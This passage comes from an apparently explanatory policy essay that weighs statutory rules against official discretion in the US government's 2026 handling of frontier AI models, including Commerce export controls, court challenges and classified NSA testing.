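A developer can plan for a strict rule if it knows the rule in advance, but after June a company could not tell which weakness in its safeguards would make it lose a product. Four House members from both parties, including Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu, raised this problem with Lutnick in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). They asked what criteria would restore access, who would decide, and whether the department had tested other developers' models against the same standard.

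Private letters make equal treatment hard to check. Commerce left GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 alone, although Anthropic said both could find the flaws in Amazon's report. Officials may have had good reasons to single out a more capable model, but rivals, customers and most of Congress could not examine those reasons. A statute can also treat companies unequally, for example through a revenue threshold, but everyone can see the threshold and argue about it.

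Courts offered little help in June. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its powers. A week later the department lifted the controls, which left a judge little to decide. The 2018 act also exempts most decisions made under it from the usual law on judicial review of federal agencies, so challengers need a narrower argument, such as that a decision violated the Constitution. OpenAI had even weaker grounds to sue, because officials had only made a request. The Pentagon case shows that judges can review security decisions, but seven months after the ultimatum they had still not decided whether Anthropic would keep the label.

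Speed is a clear advantage of official discretion. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and could not fine the developer of a general-purpose model until August 2026. The Commerce Department removed Fable from the market in an evening. If the danger had been as serious as officials believed, no existing American safety law would have let anyone act in time.

### The case for discretion

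The free-market argument that detailed rules soon go out of date also supports giving officials discretion. The NSA can revise a classified test as soon as a model beats it, while Congress might need years to amend a threshold. The lobbying firm BGR calls the voluntary framework "a workable starting point" in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Kessler told Congress that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

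Secrecy can also be useful. A published hacking test would help developers train models to pass it, and a public order to stop a particular line of cryptography research would point other countries to that research. VandeHei argues that the NSA is the only federal agency with the skill and staff to test the best models and handle an encryption crisis, and he calls its early involvement "smart, proactive thinking".

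These are good reasons to let experts choose the tests and act quickly in an emergency. They do not justify improvising the legal basis for each intervention, or keeping the August framework secret when the White House described it as unclassified. Even Anthropic, while protesting the directive, said the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

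Congress could write such a process without fixing technical limits in law. It could keep the test questions classified but publish who may order a delay, how long a delay can last before officials must justify it, and which court can hear an appeal involving secret evidence. The Senate draft reported in September would have given the federal government the power to block unsafe models. Officials would still have to judge what counts as unsafe, and they could be wrong, but a developer would know who made the decision and where to challenge it.
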